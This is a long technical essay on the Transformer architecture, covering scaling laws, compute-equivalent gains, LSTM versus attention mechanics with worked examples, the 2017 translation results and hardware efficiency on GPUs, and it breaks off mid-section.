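# The Transformer as a discrete algorithmic advance and its effect on the returns to compute

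## What does it mean for an invention to raise the returns to compute?

The Transformer is a neural-network design that eight researchers, mainly at Google, published in 2017. Nearly all of today's large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use it or a close descendant. The best language models before it were recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. The dominant kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates control what the memory keeps. The Transformer replaces this running memory with attention, an operation that lets each position in the text take in information directly from other positions.

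Within a few years, developers of large models had largely switched to the Transformer, while training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, kept growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that it rose 4.1-fold a year among notable models. At that rate, it would grow almost 5,000-fold in six years. More compute would have improved recurrent networks too, so the question is how much the Transformer added to the benefit of each unit of compute.

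### Loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually does. The penalty at one position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for one. The average penalty over a long text is the loss, also called cross-entropy, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had split its probability equally among four tokens at every position, one of them correct.

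Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. The part that no model can remove is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. A small fall in the total loss can be a large fall in the reducible loss. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, for example, lowering the total from 2.1 to 1.9 cuts the reducible loss in half.

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code. He puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These figures are not comparable with losses on other text. Pachocki also says the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

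Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of around 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's article. A design that improves the loss curve therefore accounts for only part of a modern system's ability.

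### Counting compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To predict one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens the training compute C, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is

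C ≈ 6ND

For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 2022 Transformer with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues meant Chinchilla to match the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, about an eighth below their figure. The rule is accurate enough for comparisons that span many powers of ten.

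Compute budgets have since grown, though perhaps less than outsiders assume. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That upper limit is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as these quantities grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 Transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

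L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Gundlach and colleagues list the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936 for Chinchilla and 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher. Chinchilla, the smaller model, has the lower predicted loss on nearly the same compute because Gopher was trained on too few tokens for its size.

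For any budget, then, there is a best split between parameters and tokens, and choosing it every time leaves a law in compute alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Replace D with C/(6N), differentiate the loss with respect to N and set the result to zero. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With those values both extra terms shrink at the same rate, so they merge into one:

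L − E = K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

The constant K sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent γ sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. With the constants above, γ is about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. These figures measure the returns to compute, meaning the improvement a developer gets from multiplying the budget by a given factor.

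Two cautions apply to such curves. Developers often deliberately depart from the best split between parameters and training tokens. The usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, minimises only the loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train smaller models on far more tokens to make them cheap to run. Extrapolation is the more serious concern. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Comparisons between Transformers and LSTMs often rely on this kind of extrapolation.

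### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 0.23. Whether that is a lot depends on what the same improvement would have cost by other means. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed compute as the common currency. They had in mind techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the procedure works for any improvement:

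1. Train a model with the old method on compute C and record its performance.
2. Record the performance that the new method reaches on the same C.
3. Find the compute C′ that the old method would need to get there.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the old method's reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs is 0.8, for a total loss of 2.50. The reducible loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. The new method's curve has the same exponent but sits lower, with a total loss of 2.27 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. To reach 2.27, the old method must reduce its reducible loss from 0.8 to 0.57, a factor of the square root of two. That takes half of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, or ten times the compute. The old method therefore needs 10²¹ FLOPs to match the new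 method at 10²⁰, so the gain is 10.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a related measure called effective compute, which is the gain multiplied by the compute the developer actually uses. In the example, a developer who uses 10²⁰ FLOPs with the new method has 10²¹ FLOPs of effective compute.

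Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help with everything. A single number also describes the gain fully only if the gain is the same at every compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. An improvement is scale-invariant if that function is flat and scale-dependent if it is not.

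### Lower curves, steeper curves and longer ones

The hypothetical method above lowers the curve by a constant factor. An algorithm can instead make the curve steeper, with a larger exponent, so that its advantage grows with the compute budget. It can also leave the curve unchanged but let developers move further along it by using more compute.

That last possibility is easy to miss because a loss curve doesn't show how long training takes. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 79 years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs. To finish in 100 days, about 290 such chips must work on one model at the same time, and a method whose steps must run in sequence may not provide enough parallel work for them. Large runs can also become unstable and fail. Gundlach and colleagues list several advances that a count of FLOPs largely misses. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention,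 saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, and methods for splitting a model across chips make large runs feasible.

The table compares a small developer, with 10²⁰ FLOPs, and a large one, with 10²⁴, using the hypothetical old method as the baseline. The steeper curve crosses the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and has an exponent 1.5 times as large. In the last two rows, the old method can't be used beyond 10²¹ FLOPs, and a new method with the same curve lifts that limit.

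| Method | Loss, small developer | Loss, large developer | Compute-equivalent gain, small / large | Reducible loss, small ÷ large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2.50 | 1.90 | baseline | 4 |
| Curve lowered by a constant factor | 2.27 | 1.84 | 10 / 10 | 4 |
| Steeper curve | 2.27 | 1.77 | 10 / 1,000 | 8 |
| Old method, unusable beyond 10²¹ | 2.50 | 2.27 | baseline | 1.4 |
| Same curve, limit lifted | 2.50 | 1.90 | 1 / undefined | 4 |

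The final column measures the returns to compute by showing how much a developer gains from having 10,000 times as much. Lowering the curve helps every developer as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but it leaves this column at 4. Strictly speaking, such an invention makes compute go further without raising the returns to adding more. The steeper curve raises those returns. Lifting the limit also raises them, but only for developers with enough compute to go beyond it, so the small developer gains nothing. The large developer's gain from lifting the limit is undefined because no amount of compute would have brought the limited old method to a loss of 1.90.

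The lowered curve and the steeper curve give the small developer the same loss, so an experiment at 10²⁰ FLOPs could not distinguish them. Below 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the steeper method would do worse than the old one, and at 10¹⁶ the old method would match it with a tenth of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for real algorithms and conclude that developers with large budgets gain more from scale-dependent progress than small ones do.

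When the slopes are unequal, "the gain at 10²⁴" is ambiguous because 10²⁴ FLOPs could be either the new method's budget or the old one's. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget and get a gain of 1,000. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget and ask how much less the new one needs. The steeper method matches the old method's 10²⁴ result with 10²² FLOPs, so by their definition the gain is 100.

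People disagree about how much of the Transformer's effect came from each of these mechanisms, and historical records do not settle the question. Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 statistical models to published results from some 231 language models. Their preferred statistical model treats progress as a growing multiplier on parameters and data, but versions with different or changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well.

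### What would count as a discrete advance

An advance is discrete if one identifiable change brings a large gain within a short interval. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, is a clear example of the opposite, a trend made up of many small gains. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* The average speedup is a little over 4% per step.

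Whether a gain counts as large depends on how fast algorithms were already improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a tenfold gain takes a bit more than two years, so a single change that delivered it at once would stand out. This comparison slightly understates how much the Transformer stands out, because the trend already includes its contribution.

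The effect of a single change is hard to isolate because the parts of a design interact. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and undid four refinements introduced after 2017. Multiplying the gains measured for each refinement separately would predict a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33.

Requiring a short interval also causes a problem if the invention makes the curve steeper. In the hypothetical example, the gain grows with the square root of compute, so with budgets rising 4.1-fold a year, it would double every year after the invention. A plot of the gain over time would show smooth progress even though nobody had invented anything else.

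## How does the Transformer work, and how does it differ from a recurrent network?

To predict the next token, a language model needs information from earlier tokens, sometimes hundreds of tokens back. Recurrent networks and Transformers differ mainly in how that information reaches the current position. Both first turn each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training.

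### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors from each token to the next. The cell state c is the longer-term memory, and the hidden state h is the portion of it that the network passes on as output. At step t the network combines the new embedding xₜ with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁:

1. It computes a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1.
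2. From the same two inputs it computes g, a vector of candidate new content, with entries between −1 and 1.
3. It updates the memory: cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
4. It computes the new hidden state, hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ). The tanh function squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.8, and at this step the forget gate f = 0.9, the input gate i = 0.5, the candidate value g = −0.4 and the output gate o = 0.5. The new cell entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52, and the hidden entry is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell entry never changes (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. Its cell fed back into itself with a fixed weight of one, and other researchers added the gate later, according to *A Critical Review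 of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015).

The gates at step t depend on hₜ₋₁, so the steps have to run in order. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. Developers can process many texts side by side, but memory limits how many long texts fit at once, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) note in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. The steps are hard to combine because the gates and the candidate are nonlinear functions of the previous state. If each step only multiplied the state by a matrix and added a vector, two consecutive steps would combine into one step of the same form. A computer could then merge steps in pairs, then merge those pairs in pairs, and finish all 1,000 in about ten rounds. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*,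 show that nonlinear recurrent networks probably have no equally good shortcut. Their argument relies on standard but unproved conjectures about computation.

The state is also the same size after 10,000 tokens as after ten. Suppose the two vectors together hold 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 16,000 bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so this state can store at most about 1,000 random tokens without error. Real text is more predictable and compresses better, but the gates still discard information before the tokens that depend on it arrive.

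Training has a related problem. It works backwards from each prediction error to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each earlier calculation would have changed the loss. For an error at token 1,000 to affect how the network processes token 1, the gradient must pass through every step in between. Along the direct route through the cell state, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate. If the gate is 0.9, about 0.003% of the gradient remains after 100 steps. If it is 0.99, 37% remains after 100 steps but only 0.004% after 1,000. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the memory of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps.

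### Attention, worked by hand

Attention gives each token direct access to the others. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The values hold the content that attention passes along. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

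Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one.

Take the three tokens "Maria lost her", with invented vectors of length two:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
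| lost | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| her | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

For "her", the dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 1.41 and 1.41, whose exponentials are 16.9, 4.1 and 4.1. Dividing each exponential by their total, 25.1, gives weights of 0.67, 0.16 and 0.16. The output is the weighted average of the three values, (0.84, 0.33), and most of it comes from "Maria".

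A language model must not use later tokens when it predicts them. It therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and so its weight to zero. With the mask, the full result is:

| Token | Weight on "Maria" | Weight on "lost" | Weight on "her" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| lost | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| her | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 | (0.84, 0.33) |

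No row depends on the result of another, so a computer can calculate all three at once. During training, the whole text is already available, so one pass through the network yields a prediction at every position. But when a Transformer generates text, it still produces one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with the vector length d. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of d. For vectors of length 64, scores typically differ by around 8, which makes one weight about 3,000 times another. Softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the scores, so training gets almost no gradient through it. After the division, scores typically differ by about 1, which makes one weight about 2.7 times another.

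### The rest of the layer

A single weighted average blurs together whatever it combines, so Vaswani and colleagues ran several attention operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Their base model used vectors of length 512 and eight heads of length 64, which together took about as much computation as one full-width head. Translation quality was worse with one head than with eight, and slightly worse with 32.

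Attention alone does not account for word order. Swapping the first two tokens in the example, along with their vectors, would leave the output for "her" unchanged. The 2017 design encodes order by adding to each embedding a position vector made of sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths. Position vectors learned during training worked almost equally well.

After attention has moved information between positions, a feed-forward layer, which is a small two-step network, processes each position separately. In the base model, it expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative numbers to zero and shrinks the result back to 512.

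Each of these two parts has a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, so x becomes x + Sublayer(x). The training signal can pass backwards through the addition unchanged, much as it passes through an LSTM's cell when the forget gate is 1, but it travels through the stack of layers (six in the 2017 model) rather than along the text. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to keep its numbers from becoming too large or too small from layer to layer. The 2017 design normalised after the addition, whereas current designs usually normalise the input to each part.

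The original Transformer was a translation model with two stacks of such layers. An encoder processed the source sentence without a causal mask, and a decoder produced the translation, with extra attention to the encoder's output. GPT-style language models keep one masked stack and drop the encoder.

### Cost, order and distance

Vaswani and colleagues justified the design by comparing layer types. In their comparison, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token's vector, k is the number of neighbouring positions that a convolution combines, and r is the size of the neighbourhood in a restricted form of attention. O(n) means growth in proportion to n, and O(1) means no growth.

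| Layer type | Operations per layer | Sequential operations | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n²·d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n·d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k·n·d²) | O(1) | O(log_k n) |
| Self-attention, restricted | O(r·n·d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

Self-attention compares each of n tokens with all n tokens, and each comparison takes d multiplications, for a total of n²d. A recurrent layer multiplies a vector by a d × d matrix at each of n steps, for a total of nd². For a sentence of 50 tokens with d = 512, self-attention requires about 1.3 million multiplications and the recurrent layer about 13 million. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and self-attention requires more beyond that.

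The sequential column counts operations that must run one after another, and the path column counts the steps a signal takes between the two most distant positions. Like the Transformer, a convolutional network processes positions in parallel, but it needs several layers to connect distant tokens. The logarithm in the table applies to convolutions that skip over positions at widening intervals. For ordinary convolutions, the number of layers grows as n/k.

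The O(1) figure slightly understates attention's sequential operations because it counts a sum over n tokens as a single operation. Real circuits add numbers a few at a time, which takes about log₂ n rounds. Merrill and colleagues put this at 16 to 20 rounds for the sequences of 64,000 to one million tokens that developers now often train on. That is still far fewer than the 64,000 steps a recurrent network needs for even the shortest of these sequences.

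The table also leaves out much of a Transformer layer's work. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, a forward pass through one layer costs:

- 8nd² to compute the queries, keys and values and to combine the heads, which takes four d × d matrices
- 16nd² for the feed-forward layer, with two matrices of size d × 4d
- 4n²d for attention proper, half of it for the scores and half for the weighted averages

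Attention overtakes everything else when 4n²d = 24nd², or n = 6d. For the base model of 2017 that is 3,072 tokens, and at 50 tokens attention adds under 2% to the rest of the layer. A model with d = 8,192 reaches the crossover at 49,152 tokens. At a million tokens, its attention costs about 20 times as much as the rest of the layer. (Software that skips the masked half of the scores moves the crossover to 12d.)

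The rule C ≈ 6ND counts only the work that involves parameters, the 24nd² above, and ignores attention proper. For the d = 8,192 model, the omitted work is about 4% of the total computation at 2,048 tokens, but it becomes most of the total at long contexts, where the rule breaks down.

### The translation experiments

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two standard translation tasks, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They trained the models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours, and the big model, with 213 million, took 3.5 days. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences overlap with those of human reference translations.

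"Attention Is All You Need" compares its Transformer models with the best earlier systems in its main results table. GNMT (Google's previous translator), Deep-Att and MoE were recurrent. MoE also had many specialised subnetworks, only a few of which ran at a time. ByteNet and ConvS2S were convolutional. The table also includes ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.

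| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training FLOPs, German | Training FLOPs, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| Deep-Att | – | 39.2 | – | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | 40.4 | – | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
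| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, using about a third of the lowest training compute listed for any of them. On French, the base model scored below every other system listed, while the big model scored highest, using about a fifth of the lowest training compute listed for an earlier model. The big model's lead is a little uncertain, because the paper's abstract and table give its score as 41.8 but the running text gives 41.0, which would put it behind two of the ensembles.

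Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip, rather than by counting operations. For the base model, 12 hours on eight chips at 9.5 × 10¹² operations per second gives 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives about 1.0 × 10¹⁸, assuming 100,000 batches of 25,000 tokens on each side of the translation. The table is therefore closer to a comparison of chip time, which falls when a model needs less arithmetic or keeps the chips busier.

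These ratios also aren't compute-equivalent gains. No earlier system in the table reached 27.3 on German, so the paper doesn't show how much compute the older designs would have needed to reach that score. Ensembles are a poor guide, since training several copies of a model is an inefficient way to use more compute.

The experiments showed that the Transformer improved with size, at least over a small range. Widening the base model's vectors from 256 to 512 to 1,024 numbers lowered perplexity on held-out German translations from 5.75 to 4.92 to 4.66. Outside translation, a four-layer Transformer trained with little tuning on only 40,000 sentences analysed English grammar better than a widely used parser, though not as well as the best specialised recurrent network.

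### What the design gave up

Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of attention scores. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proved that no exact method, and not even many approximations, can avoid this quadratic cost on every input if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis, which set a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve certain logic problems, with a faster algorithm in October 2026. The quadratic cost may still be unavoidable, because the hypothesis can fail without its consequences being false, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

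Some of those consequences for attention have independent support. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that other proofs of the quadratic bound rely on a different conjecture, which is that no algorithm can solve the orthogonal vectors problem in much less than n² time. The problem is to decide whether two sets of n lists of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each set, that never has a one in the same place. The refutation doesn't disprove this conjecture. All these bounds concern worst cases, so they don't rule out variants of attention that need less compute and work well on ordinary text.

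Longer text also takes more memory. A model that generates text must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, since every new query needs them. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that standard attention with 32 heads of length 128 takes 512 mebibytes per layer at 32,000 tokens, so a model with 32 such layers would need 16 gibibytes for a single conversation of that length. Sharing keys and values among heads cuts the total to a quarter. A modern recurrent layer in the same study needs about 1 mebibyte at any length because it compresses the past, but this compression makes it worse at retrieving details. When Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small models to look up one entry in a long list of bits, the Transformer's accuracy stayed perfect as the list grew, while the recurrent network's fell.

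The Transformer fares worse on tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. A recurrent network can update the ball's position after every swap. In a Transformer, the number of layers limits the longest chain of dependent calculations, however long the text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a formal version of this limit for Transformers whose internal numbers have a precision of order log n bits, enough to specify a position in a text of length n. Such Transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking the cups and solving systems of linear equations both lie outside TC⁰, but nobody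 has proved it.

Experiments fit the theory. In the *Olmo Hybrid* tests, the Transformer's accuracy at tracking swaps fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent network's accuracy stayed near perfect. In the study of parallelisability, only nonlinear recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the Transformer would have similar limits. If so, training that fast rules out tracking long chains of steps. Newer results suggest that fast training is possible with less severe limits than the Transformer's. Some linear recurrent networks can track the cups, and Merrill and colleagues show that these networks need only slightly more sequential time than a Transformer.

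The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large Transformer may handle every case that arises in practice. It also covers only a single pass through the network, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, each building on the tokens before it. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), problems as hard as the cups need only a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that with no limit on the number of steps, a Transformer can carry out any computation. However, the model has to produce those steps one after another, so reasoning in writing brings back the sequential work that the Transformer removed from training on text.

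## Why did the Transformer run so well on the chips of its time?

Developers train language models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips can perform trillions of operations per second, but only if memory supplies numbers fast enough and there is enough independent work to keep the whole chip busy. During training, a Transformer meets both conditions much more easily than an LSTM because it processes all the tokens of a text at once.

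### Arithmetic speed and memory speed

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and recent GPUs also have circuits for multiplying matrices. Most of the data is in a large main memory outside the processor, and a small, fast memory is on the processor. In Nvidia's H100, the main memory holds 80 gigabytes and delivers up to 3 terabytes per second, according to Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter (2024), in *FlashRNN*. The fast memory holds 256 kilobytes in each of the chip's 132 processing blocks but delivers about 33 terabytes per second.

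Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Adding two long lists of 32-bit numbers moves 12 bytes per addition (two numbers in, one out), so its intensity is 1/12. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 2 × 1,024³ operations but moves only 3 × 1,024² four-byte numbers. Its intensity is about 171, because the chip uses each input number 1,024 times.

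The roofline model turns intensity into an upper limit on speed:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

This limit rises with intensity up to a value called the ridge point, then stays flat. Memory sets the limit below the ridge point, and arithmetic sets it above. For the P100, the chip that Vaswani and colleagues used in 2017, Nvidia lists a peak of 10.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, which puts the ridge point at 14.5 operations per byte. Adding lists can therefore use at most 0.6% of the chip's peak speed, while the matrix multiplication can in principle use all of it.

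### An LSTM and a Transformer on the same chip

Take an LSTM whose hidden state has d = 1,024 numbers. Its three gates and its candidate vector each need a d × d matrix to multiply the previous hidden state, for a total of 4d² recurrent weights, or 16.8 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. At every step, ordinary software reads all of these weights from main memory and multiplies them by B hidden states, one for each text in the batch. That takes 8d²B operations. The weights account for 16d² bytes, and the hidden states and results for another 20dB. For small batches, the intensity is about B/2:

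LSTM: 8d²B / (16d² + 20dB)

A Transformer with vectors of the same length has a matrix of exactly this size at the start of each feed-forward layer. In training, the chip multiplies it by the vectors of all B × T tokens at once, where T is the length of each text:

Transformer: 8d²BT / (16d² + 20dBT)

For texts of 512 tokens on a P100, the two formulas give:

| Texts in batch | LSTM, operations per byte | LSTM, highest share of peak | Transformer, operations per byte | Transformer, highest share of peak |
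|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% | 158 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 14% | 293 | 100% |
| 16 | 7.8 | 54% | 372 | 100% |
| 64 | 29.7 | 100% | 400 | 100% |

Memory bandwidth limits the LSTM's speed until the batch reaches about 30 texts. With 16 texts, reading the weights 512 times takes 11.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 6.5. The Transformer reads its matrix once, in 0.02 milliseconds, and a single 50-token sentence is enough to put it past the ridge point, where arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory bandwidth.

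This advantage grows with the length of the texts. The 2017 translation models used batches of about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens, or roughly 3,100 of each per chip. At 50 tokens per sentence, that is about 60 sentences, enough for an LSTM to pass the ridge point too. But if the same number of tokens comes as 1,000-token documents, each chip has only three texts, and the LSTM can use at most 10% of the chip. The gap is therefore larger for language models trained on long documents than for the translation models that made the Transformer known. A larger batch would help the LSTM, but memory limits the batch size, and beyond some size each additional text improves the training update less.

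Measurements on Google's first TPU show the same pattern. Google had used this chip since 2015 to run trained networks. It could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second but read only 34 gigabytes of weights per second, so its ridge point was about 2,700 operations per byte. (*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives 1,350 because it counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation.) Two LSTMs with batches of 64 and 96 reached 3.7 and 2.8 trillion operations per second, or 3% to 4% of the peak. A convolutional network, which reuses each weight many more times, reached 86 trillion.

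### How far better software closed the gap

The roofline is only an upper limit, and early LSTM software fell far below it. In *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016) ran an LSTM with 512 hidden units and a batch of 64 on an Nvidia M40. A simple implementation reached 0.4 trillion operations per second, out of a possible 5.8 trillion. Each matrix multiplication split into only 16 pieces of work for the chip's 24 processing blocks, leaving at least a third of the blocks idle. The software also launched every small operation separately and wrote the results to main memory in between.

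Merging matrices that share an input made the program 1.9 times as fast. Running independent multiplications in parallel raised the speedup to 2.8 times, and merging the small operations raised it to 5.3. Running several layers at once brought the total to 11 times, at which point the program ran at about two-thirds of the chip's peak speed. Nvidia added these improvements to its standard software library.

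*Persistent RNNs* (Diamos, Sengupta and colleagues, 2016) avoided the repeated reading of weights by keeping the recurrent weights in the processor's registers for the whole text, so the chip read them from main memory only once. On an Nvidia Titan X with a batch of four, this raised the speed of a simple recurrent layer from 0.099 to 2.8 trillion operations per second, out of a possible 6.1 trillion. But the weights have to fit in the registers, and this layer, with 1,152 units, nearly filled the 5.5 megabytes available. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices instead of one, so at the same precision it would have to be half as wide.

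By 2017, expert programmers could run LSTMs of moderate size quite efficiently. But the steps still had to run in order, and each ended with a pause while all parts of the chip exchanged results.

### Operations and hours

Training time depends on more than the number of operations:

time = FLOPs / (number of chips × peak speed × hardware utilisation)

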